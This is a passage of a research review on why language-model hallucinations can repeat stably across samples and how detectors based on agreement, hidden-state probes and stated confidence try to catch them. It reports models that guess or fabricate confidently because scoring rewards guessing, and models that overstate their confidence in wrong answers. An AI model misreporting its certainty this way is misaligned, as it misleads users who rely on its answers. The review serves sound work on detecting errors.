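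The design of such a comparison partly explains scores near 0.5. If a three-token answer has an average token probability of at least 95%, the model will produce exactly that answer at least 86% of the time at temperature 1, and more often at lower temperatures. Right and wrong answers will both recur in most samples, so a detector will have little disagreement to use.

An AUROC of 0.51 would be hard to explain if it covered all the questions. Semantic entropy scored at least 0.82 on unstable errors in Tan and colleagues' tests, and with a = 0.82, the formula above gives an overall score of 0.51 only if 97% of errors look like right answers. The result is still useful to someone who already rejects every answer below 95% probability, because it suggests that resampling the rest adds almost nothing. The entropy of the model's final layer scored higher on the same answers, at 0.69 for Mistral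 and 0.73 for Qwen3.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations persist because training and evaluation reward guessing. They propose changing how existing tests are scored rather than adding new tests for hallucination.

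*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench among the widely used tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, and that the reward models used in post-training learn the same preference.

These arguments explain why a model guesses, but its guess could still change from run to run. The same scoring also rewards making the same guess every time. Suppose a model accurately estimates that one answer has a 30% chance of being right and seven others have a 10% chance each. Always giving the first answer earns an average of 0.30 points, while picking answers in proportion to their chances earns 0.3² + 7 × 0.1² = 0.16. The model therefore scores higher by repeating an answer that has a 70% chance of being wrong.

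This kind of training would turn unstable errors into stable ones without teaching the model anything false. The rise in high-probability errors during Tülu 3's final stage fits this account, because that stage rewarded answers an automatic checker marked correct. However, none of these studies trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared how often its errors repeated.

### Reasoning before answering

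Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. To isolate the effect of this step, Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. At temperature 0.6, he sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. He calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match.

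| Benchmark and model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 | 0.263 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons, including the four not shown. The two modes did not fail on the same problems, which could have distorted the result. For example, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 MATH-500 problems without reasoning, but on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

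Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. As with the larger models in Tan and colleagues' study, the models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were harder to detect by checking whether answers agreed. Althoubi tested only one family of models in this way, and the experiment does not explain why separate chains of reasoning end at the same wrong answer.

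### Low temperature

A user can also make an error more stable by lowering the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. The chance that ten runs all return the wrong answer is 3%. It rises to 19% at temperature 0.5 and 87% at temperature 0.2, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they resampled high-probability errors at different temperatures:

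| Temperature | Errors that persisted, Mistral 7B | Errors that persisted, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

Rates of stable errors from different studies are directly comparable only if the studies sampled at the same temperature. Tan and colleagues, for example, sampled at 0.5, and Arana and colleagues at 0.7.

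Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 barely improved detection in this group of answers. The AUROC of the agreement measure rose from 0.512 to 0.548 for Mistral and from 0.506 to 0.525 for Qwen3. Even at temperature 1.0, only about one in eight Mistral samples and one in nine Qwen3 samples contained the right answer.

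## Do models give stable answers to prompts that have no true answer?

Most of the errors in the resampling experiments were on questions that had a right answer. The right response to a nonsensical prompt with no true answer, like Halperin's on Baroque music, is to reject the premise. A model that receives such a prompt many times may reject the premise every time, fabricate the same answer every time, fabricate a new answer every time, or switch between rejecting and fabricating.

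Most benchmarks report how often a model fabricates but not whether its fabrications are stable, because they collect only one answer per prompt. Suppose two models each reject 50 of 100 nonsensical prompts. The first rejects the same 50 on every run, while the second has a 50% chance of rejecting each prompt. Both score 50%, but on a second run the first model repeats its decision on all 100 prompts and the second on only about 50.

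A very high or very low score does limit how much the decision can vary. If a model rejects a share r of prompts on average, two independent runs of the same prompt give the same decision at least 1 − 2r(1 − r) of the time. This minimum is 50% for a model that rejects half its prompts and 98% for one that rejects 1%. It applies only to the decision to accept or reject, and the content of the fabricated answers could still change completely.

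### Pushback on nonsense and false premises

Gostev used 13 techniques to build the nonsensical questions in BullshitBench. The questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and they look sensible and use real terminology. Three judge models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense, and the final score is the mean of their grades.

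Arena reports rates of clear pushback from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The last column of the table shows the results of the formula above for some of these rates.

| Model | Clear pushback | Minimum agreement between two runs on whether to push back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% | 66% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% | 56% |
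| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini must therefore have very consistently failed to push back clearly, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro could have been anywhere from completely consistent to completely random. The newest models in these results date from early 2026, and progress up to then was uneven. The rate of clear pushback rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among Google's models, it rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

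An independent critique of the benchmark's method, *BullshitBench v2*, examines 8,000 published responses from 80 of these combinations, one per question from each. It argues that the grades mix two abilities, noticing nonsense and refusing to go along with it. In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and created a scoring method for it. All three judges gave this response the lowest grade.

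A keyword search found explicit signs of recognition in 194 of the 3,242 responses with the lowest grade (6%). The search could have missed recognition phrased in other words, but it gives no reason to think that most of the low grades are wrong. The lowest grade is also defensible, because a user who receives a scoring method for a made-up legal concept may use it. However, the grades are a coarse measure of stability, because a model could question the term in one run, accept it without comment in the next, and get the lowest grade both times.

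More reasoning did not reliably raise scores. In the critique's 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels, it raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive. The critique points instead to response length. Outside the Claude family, reasoning made responses longer on average, and the judges mark down a response if the answer outweighs the pushback.

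With reasoning off, for example, Gemini 3 Pro answered one legal question with "There is zero attributable elasticity." With reasoning on, it called the same question "magnificent" and worked out an answer. One response at each setting is too few to tell whether reasoning or random sampling caused the difference.

Anthropic also tests its own models on false premises. Claude Opus 4.7 pushed back on 77.2% of them, more than any other recent Anthropic model except Claude Mythos, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news story about the model's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 has no section on false premises, but it reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

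Small models also differ widely. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, 42 to 62 percentage points more than the Gemma, Llama and Ministral models it was compared with. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. These percentages are not comparable with Arena's because the questions and scoring differ.

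### Invented terms and entities

Other benchmarks ask about things that do not exist, so any information a model gives about them is fabricated. *HalluLens* (2025) includes two such tests. One asks about animals, plants and medicines whose names combine parts of real names, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". The other asks about businesses, events and products that language models invented. The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of prompts on which the model treats the invention as real.

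In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used the same idea on a much larger scale, with 62,411 invented names. They made new terms by replacing words in real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and made new entities by joining parts of real names, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded any name that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. A few of the remaining names may still refer to something real.

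The benchmark has four basic types of question. One is about whether the thing exists, and the others are about its meaning, date or place, which assumes that it exists. A judge model classifies each response as an abstention or not, and every non-abstention counts as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates for a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
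|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

All five models fabricated more often when asked what a term meant than when asked whether it existed. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked both questions about the same terms, it must have explained at least 32% of them even though it did not confirm that they existed when asked directly. Repeating the question about meaning would not reveal this contradiction. A detector that rewords questions would also miss it if every rewording presupposed that the term existed.

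Llama 3 70B supplied a meaning for 51% of the invented terms, about twice the rate of the 8B model, so larger models were not always safer. The models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some low rates partly reflect a general tendency not to answer.

The results may also apply to obscure things that do exist. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real names, compared with 0.322 for common ones. But the benchmark measures only how often models abstain, not whether a model that invents a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" would invent the same one again.

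### Refusals lost in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a model almost stop refusing to answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. But in standard training all the problems were meant to be solvable, so a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned none.

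They also used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to turn solvable problems into unsolvable ones, for example by removing a necessary fact. One such problem describes a row of consecutive numbers on a blackboard, gives the average of those left after someone erases one, and asks which number is missing. The problem doesn't give the row's starting number, so it has no unique answer. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

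In a second version of the training, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unsolvable ones and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" on these problems. The table shows the resulting refusal rates on 246 unsolvable mathematics problems and on SelfAware, a set of 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model | Mathematics, standard | Mathematics, 10% unsolvable | SelfAware, standard | SelfAware, 10% unsolvable |
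|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |

Song and colleagues found that standard training could reduce refusals by more than 80%. Training with unsolvable problems restored refusals in the three larger models, even on factual questions, though accuracy on solvable mathematics usually fell by a few points. The smallest model barely learned to refuse unsolvable mathematics.

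Refusal rates were so low after standard training that the decision to answer must have been almost completely stable. For example, a model that refuses 1% of the problems on each run makes the same decision on two runs for at least 98% of them. Song and colleagues did not test whether a model that made up the answer 37 would give the same answer again.

The experiment tested training that never rewards refusals, but reinforcement learning can also reward them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BullshitBench is newer evidence that an extensively post-trained model can still reject most nonsensical prompts.

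### Do fabricated answers repeat?

Few published experiments resample answers to nonsensical prompts, so the evidence on whether fabrications repeat is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from measuring models' confidence in their answers. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions rested on a false assumption. The models' confidence did little to distinguish these from the sound questions, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

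By contrast, when Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries, the model was much less confident about the invented ones (AUROC 0.90). An unfamiliar name may therefore lower a model's confidence even when a false assumption about familiar things does not. But only one small model was tested on invented countries.

High confidence in individual tokens also does not guarantee that a long answer will repeat. Wagner's measure is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If a 100-token answer has an average token probability of 90%, the chance of getting exactly the same text again at temperature 1 is less than 0.003%. Other runs might reword the same fabrication or produce a different one.

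Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Shared Imagination*. They had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 academic subjects and mark one option as correct. Other models, or the same model in a new session, then tried to answer. When they answered, the models chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

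The rate rose to 86% when the question writer had first written a paragraph about the invented concept, although the answering model never saw the paragraph. Models also refused less often. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, answered 44% of the questions written without a paragraph and 87% of those written with one.

Part of this agreement probably comes from how models write tests. Most of the models that wrote questions made the longest option the marked answer in more than half of their questions based on a paragraph. But Zhou and colleagues could not explain the full effect with length or other simple clues, and they did much worse than the models on the 340 questions they tried themselves. The base version of Mistral 7B also scored well, so post-training is not necessary for the effect.

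The experiment suggests that fabrications follow shared patterns, but models can agree more easily when choosing among four options than when inventing an answer. Churilov's newer results on software packages are stronger evidence of this, because five models independently produced the same 104 nonexistent names without being given options.

Invented material in a prompt can also change a model's answers about real facts. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements were correct, then asked again after adding 100 other statements to the prompt. Some came from well-known fiction, such as one placing SpongeBob's home, Bikini Bottom, in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

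The invented names generally changed the models' answers more, and models often stopped accepting over half the true statements they had previously accepted. Dies and colleagues always took the model's most likely choice, so these changes came from the added text rather than random sampling. A model may therefore repeat a fabrication when the prompt stays the same but drop it when the surrounding conversation changes.

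### Stable premises and changing details

Whether a fabrication counts as stable also depends on granularity, meaning how finely a detector divides the answers before comparing them. Suppose someone asks a model five times to describe the Treaty of Velmark, which does not exist, and gets these answers:

| Run | Was there a treaty? | What did it settle? | Year | Chief negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
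| 1 | Yes | A border dispute | 1742 | Count Adler |
| 2 | Yes | A border dispute | 1742 | Baron Holm |
| 3 | Yes | A border dispute | 1756 | Count Adler |
| 4 | Yes | A border dispute | 1761 | Lars Brandt |
| 5 | Yes | A border dispute | 1738 | Baron Holm |
| **Pairs that agree** | **10 of 10** | **10 of 10** | **1 of 10** | **2 of 10** |

The model accepts the false premise every time and tells much the same story, but the details change. Detectors would score these answers very differently:

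| Method | What it compares | Result for the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-or-reject label | Each answer's response to the premise | No disagreement |
| S_H | Topics and sentence embeddings, pooled over all answers | Probably low instability |
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | The embedding of each whole answer | Probably a small distance |
| Semantic entropy | The meaning of each whole answer | 1.61 nats, the maximum for five answers |
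| SelfCheckGPT | Each sentence of one answer with the other answers | 0 for the treaty and the dispute; 0.75 for the year and the negotiator |

For the SelfCheckGPT scores, run 1 is the main answer and the other four are samples. Semantic entropy is high because no two answers agree on every detail, so none entails another. It would fall to zero if the user asked only what the treaty had settled, since every run would then give the same answer. So the wording of the question can change the score even when the model would fabricate the same things.

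Comparing individual claims could expose this fabrication through its dates and names. But SelfCheckGPT would give its lowest hallucination score to the most basic falsehood, that the treaty existed. A user who removed the two suspect details would still have a short, consistent account of a fictitious treaty.

A response that correctly rejects an invented term can still include details that change between samples. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had abstained and found that 23 made specific factual claims about related concepts. Eleven of the 64 contained false information. Comparing responses claim by claim might therefore flag a correct rejection, and the flag would sometimes be justified because the response also contains false information.

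### Thirty answers to each of twelve questions

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, measured how stable a Gemini model's answers were over repeated runs, including on questions that have no settled answer but are not nonsensical. They asked the model each of 12 questions 30 times at temperature 0.7. Four were about the model's own experience, four were about unsettled philosophical problems such as free will, and four had checkable answers, including a proof that the square root of two is irrational.

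A language model reduced each response to a core claim. For the first eight questions, the claim was a stance (affirms, denies, uncertain or depends) and a brief reason; for the checkable ones, it was the conclusion and the method. Balani and Panda then measured instability as the mean pairwise cosine distance between the claims.

| Questions | Mean instability | Range over four questions |
|---|---|---|
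| The model's own experience | 0.343 | 0.295–0.384 |
| Unsettled philosophy | 0.192 | 0.181–0.197 |
| Checkable answers | 0.105 | 0.063–0.187 |

The philosophical questions scored closer to the checkable questions than to those about the model's experience, so the lack of a settled answer did not by itself make responses very unstable. The groups overlap slightly in Balani and Panda's figures, although they write that the three do not overlap. A question about whether a piece of code was correct scored 0.187, higher than the question on free will at 0.181. The difference between the philosophical and checkable groups was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057).

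The high score for questions about the model's experience may be due to the set-up as well as the subject. An extra prompt before each of these questions, but not those in the other two groups, told the model to focus on its own processing. Asking the same questions without that prompt would help separate the two effects.

Balani and Panda planned to test whether instability was related to correctness, but the model answered all four checkable questions correctly in every run, so there were no errors to compare. The instability score was still about three times as high for the most unstable question as for the most stable one. This variation must have come from the methods or wording of the answers, because their conclusions were always right.

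The philosophy scores are harder to interpret because Balani and Panda do not report how often the model took each stance. A score of 0.19 could come from thirty "it depends" answers that give different reasons, or from a mixture of "yes" and "no" answers in similar language.

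## Can signals inside the model separate stable errors from knowledge?

When every sampled answer agrees, comparing the answers gives a detector no further information. But some of the model's internal activations may differ between a stable error and a known fact. These activations cannot prove that an answer is true, as the example of the two prime ministers showed. They help a detector only if they usually differ between the two cases, which researchers have to test by experiment.

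They have tried five main signals:

| Signal | How a detector calculates it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities, which some commercial services provide |
| Final-layer entropy | Measures how widely the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Semantic Energy | Averages the raw scores of the answer's tokens, before the model turns them into probabilities | Raw scores |
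| Hidden-state probe | Applies a trained classifier to the model's internal numbers | The model's weights, and usually labelled answers for training |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is, or whether its answer is true | Text alone, or the probabilities of "yes" and "no" |

### What ten samples miss

*Not One Belief* (2026) points out that token entropy and semantic entropy both depend on the model's next-token probabilities. Sampling gives only a rough estimate of these probabilities. If a model gives an answer with a probability of 98%, ten runs will all agree 82% of the time. At 90%, they will do so 35% of the time. A detector that uses the probabilities directly can distinguish these two cases even when all ten sampled answers match.

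Final-layer entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other tokens. If the top token has a probability of 96% and one other token has the remaining 4%, the entropy is 0.17 nats. If that 4% is instead split evenly among 40 tokens, the entropy is 0.32 nats. The second pattern may mean that the model has no clear alternative in memory.

In their test on answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, where agreement barely beat chance, Huang and colleagues also tried other signals:

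| Signal | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Gap between the top two raw scores | 0.609 | 0.697 |

Final-layer entropy was only slightly better than average token probability, which is easier to obtain. With 500 wrong and 500 right answers per model, each value has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the lead could be due to chance.

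The paper's other figures for agreement are inconsistent with its AUROC. For Mistral, the paper reports a false-positive rate of 8.2% when the detector catches 95% of errors, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.87. The low AUROC is more plausible because such answers seldom vary.

Final-layer entropy had a modest practical benefit. Huang and colleagues used it to reject the most uncertain fifth of answers above the 95% threshold. Accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3. By these figures, the filter removed about 30% of Mistral's high-probability errors and 37% of Qwen3's, but more than half of the answers it rejected were correct.

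When the models made high-probability errors, the first token of the right answer sometimes still ranked near the top of all possible tokens. On TriviaQA, its median rank was 6 for Mistral and 5 for Qwen3. On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, the median ranks were 42 and 16.

### Semantic Energy

A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The conversion keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. With two candidate tokens, logits of 22 and 17 give probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, and so do logits of 12 and 7.

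Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, propose using that discarded level. They argue that logits tend to be higher on material the model has seen often in training. As in semantic entropy, the software samples several answers and groups them by meaning. The energy of a token is minus its logit, and the uncertainty of a group is

U = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in each answer),

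where the sum runs over the answers in the group and n is the total number of samples. If all the answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is always zero, but U still varies from question to question.

Ma and colleagues report that nearly half of such unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. They tested two models on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of Chinese questions, and calculated separate results for the questions on which all samples agreed:

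| Model | CSQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.667 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 0.589 | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy scores 0.5 in all four cases because it gives every question the same value. The improvement over this baseline is real but small, and it may not come from using the raw logits. No other baseline was tested, and average token probability also varies among unanimous answers. A comparison with token probability would show whether the raw logits add anything.

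Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, so it does not change the usual training loss. Training therefore does not directly make a model's logits higher for familiar material, and any link between logit size and familiarity could vary from model to model.

### Do the middle layers give any warning?

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model calculates the next-token logits from the final hidden state. Huang and colleagues examined earlier layers with the "logit lens", which applies the same calculation to an intermediate hidden state. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

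High-probability errors and right answers developed similarly across the models' layers. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, the final prediction ranked first and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average for errors and 27.3 for right answers. In Qwen3, which has 36, this happened at about layer 35.3 for both. Huang and colleagues conclude that the internal representations exhibit "no early warning signal".

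Their appendix gives reason to doubt this. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to tell 2,000 high-probability errors from 2,000 high-probability right answers using the hidden state at one layer. For a version of Mistral with ten passes of standard preference training, the probes' AUROC was 0.74 at layer 8, 0.77 at layer 16, 0.79 at layer 24 and 0.80 at layer 31. Before a hidden state favours any token, it can evidently contain information about whether an answer is right, which the logit lens cannot detect.

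The source of the 2,000 errors is unclear. The appendix also gives results for the base model, although the main results count only 97 high-probability errors for it. The probes' lead over final-layer entropy is uncertain because the two tests used different versions of Mistral.

### Probes on errors that repeat

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token's hidden state it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to read is "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

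Orgad and colleagues then asked each TriviaQA question 30 times at temperature 1 and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They trained more probes to recognize each pattern from a single answer. Across four models, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that produced the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples.

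The lower figures measure how well a probe distinguishes repeated errors from everything else, including other kinds of error. They don't show how well it can tell that a stable error is wrong, because a probe could be good at recognizing wrong answers and still be bad at predicting whether an error will repeat.

Tan and colleagues' probe result of 0.81 is more direct evidence, because they compared stable errors with right answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) is another close test, limited to questions about company finances on which all eight samples agreed. On the FinQA dataset, a probe of the hidden state before the model began its answer had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 across three models, better than signals from the output. On TAT-QA, each model had only 44 to 74 unanimous errors, too few to establish an advantage.

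*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) may explain why these scores are not higher. It separates hallucinations that follow a misleading association in the training data from those that don't. The first kind produces hidden states that largely overlap with those of right answers, because in both cases the model is recalling a strong association. Many of the mix-ups that Huang and colleagues found, such as Ian Fleming for John le Carré, look like this kind. The paper calls standard detectors "ineffective" on such errors, but the results above suggest that probes can still catch some repeated ones.

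Some of these errors may be easier to detect because the model has the right answer. *HACK* (2025) studies hallucinations that a model produces with high certainty even though it has the relevant knowledge. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of the hallucinations that one Mistral model produced despite having the knowledge were above the threshold for high certainty in one prompt setting. A probe might find traces of the right answer in these cases, but not if the model never learned it.

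### How much do hidden states add?

A high AUROC for a probe does not show that detecting errors required the model's internal state, since simpler signals might have done as well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from a model's output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states to it raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on step-by-step reasoning scored 0.81, while a detector that used only the text scored 0.77 or 0.78.

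Both results cover errors in general, so the benefit for stable errors could be larger than they show. Suppose one error in ten is stable and a probe raises the AUROC on those errors by 0.1. If it changes nothing else, the overall AUROC rises by only 0.01. To measure the benefit for stable errors, a developer needs separate results for answers on which all samples agree.

### Training on entropy or on correctness

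The distinctions a probe can detect depend on its training labels. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict whether an answer would have high or low semantic entropy. This training doesn't require an answer key. Once trained, a probe needs only one run of the model, so it uses much less compute than repeated sampling.

However, its labels, like semantic entropy itself, don't distinguish stable errors from knowledge. If a model names the same wrong target for sotorasib in all ten runs, the training label is "low entropy", just as it would be for ten correct answers. The better the probe learns to predict these labels, the more similar its scores for the two cases become. An imperfect probe might separate them by accident, but it isn't trained to do so.

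A probe trained on correctness receives different labels for stable errors and correct answers, so it can learn any difference that exists in the hidden states. But if most of the errors in its training data are unstable, it could do well just by learning to recognize uncertainty. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by training a probe on a set where every error was stable. An ordinary correctness probe, if trained mostly on unstable errors, might score below 0.81 on stable ones. A developer who wants to catch stable errors should resample the training questions to find them and include plenty of them in the training set.

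### New topics

A probe trained on one subject may not work on another. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the researchers replaced any value below 0.5 with one minus that value. This is reasonable for testing whether a hidden state contains relevant information, but it overstates practical performance, because a user without labelled answers would not know that a probe's scores had reversed.

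Even with this adjustment, the transferred probes rarely did better than a detector based on logits. Transfer worked best between tasks that required similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several separate ways, each tied to particular skills.

Stable errors seem to make it harder for probes to transfer between subjects. In Tan and colleagues' test, moving a probe between trivia and science questions lowered its AUROC by about 0.06 on stable errors but only 0.02 on unstable ones.

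### Asking the model

A detector can also ask the model to rate its confidence or to judge its own answer. A common version of the second approach, which *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses, is

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where the two probabilities on the right are those of the model's reply when asked whether the answer is correct. On stable errors in Tan and colleagues' test, a similar measure averaged 0.72 on trivia questions but only 0.61 on science questions.

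Huang and colleagues tried a simpler approach on high-probability answers. They told each model to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident.

| Model | High-probability errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 98.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 18.3% | 92.0% |

If the models had withdrawn answers at random, they would have lost right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. Qwen3 did much better, with a result equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.70, though it lost a third of its right answers. The other three models scored between 0.52 and 0.55. The paper's main text pairs the 65.2% with an error reduction of only 5.6%, apparently by mixing figures from different models. When Huang and colleagues instead told the Tülu model to review its previous answer, it withdrew or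 changed almost every answer and kept only 1.9% of its right ones.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) helps explain such results. It traces the components of a model that produce a stated confidence score, then tests how they respond to different answers. A plausible wrong answer changed the score about as much as the true answer did. The paper concludes that these components respond to the answer the model has settled on and are largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct.

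How a detector presents the answer to the model also matters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence rose from close to 0 to as high as 60% when the answer was presented as the model's own. A detector might therefore work better if it presented the answer as someone else's.

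Another approach is to ask the model for its confidence in each of several rival answers. If it gives 90% to one city as a country's capital and 80% to another, at least one figure is too high, because the total exceeds 100%. But a model with a firm misconception may give high confidence to its wrong answer and low confidence to the alternatives, the same pattern it would show if its answer were right. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* predicts that this approach will show little difference between right and wrong answers in such cases.

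Newer models still state high confidence in many of their errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions with hard-to-find evidence. Of the 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence rating, 120 were rated at least 80 out of 100 and 15 were rated below 50. These were errors of all kinds, so the figures do not give a rate for stable errors.

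### Unknown names and false premises

When a question is about something invented, a detector could check whether the model recognizes the name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many separate features. Some of these features mark whether a model recognizes a person or thing, such as an athlete or a film. Changing them affected whether the chat version of the model refused to answer, so they play a causal part in that decision.

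Such a feature might flag the invented Treaty of Velmark even if the model produced the same account of it on every run. It would probably not flag Halperin's Baroque prompt, because quantum chromodynamics, figured bass and gluons are all real and well documented, and only the connection between them is false.

Familiar names can also come from fiction. Dies and colleagues' fictional terms included words from Dothraki and Na'vi, two languages created for the screen. A model may well have seen these words in training, so recognizing them does not show that a statement is about the real world. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about newly invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", as neither true nor false. A probe trained only on true and false statements cannot assign this third label.

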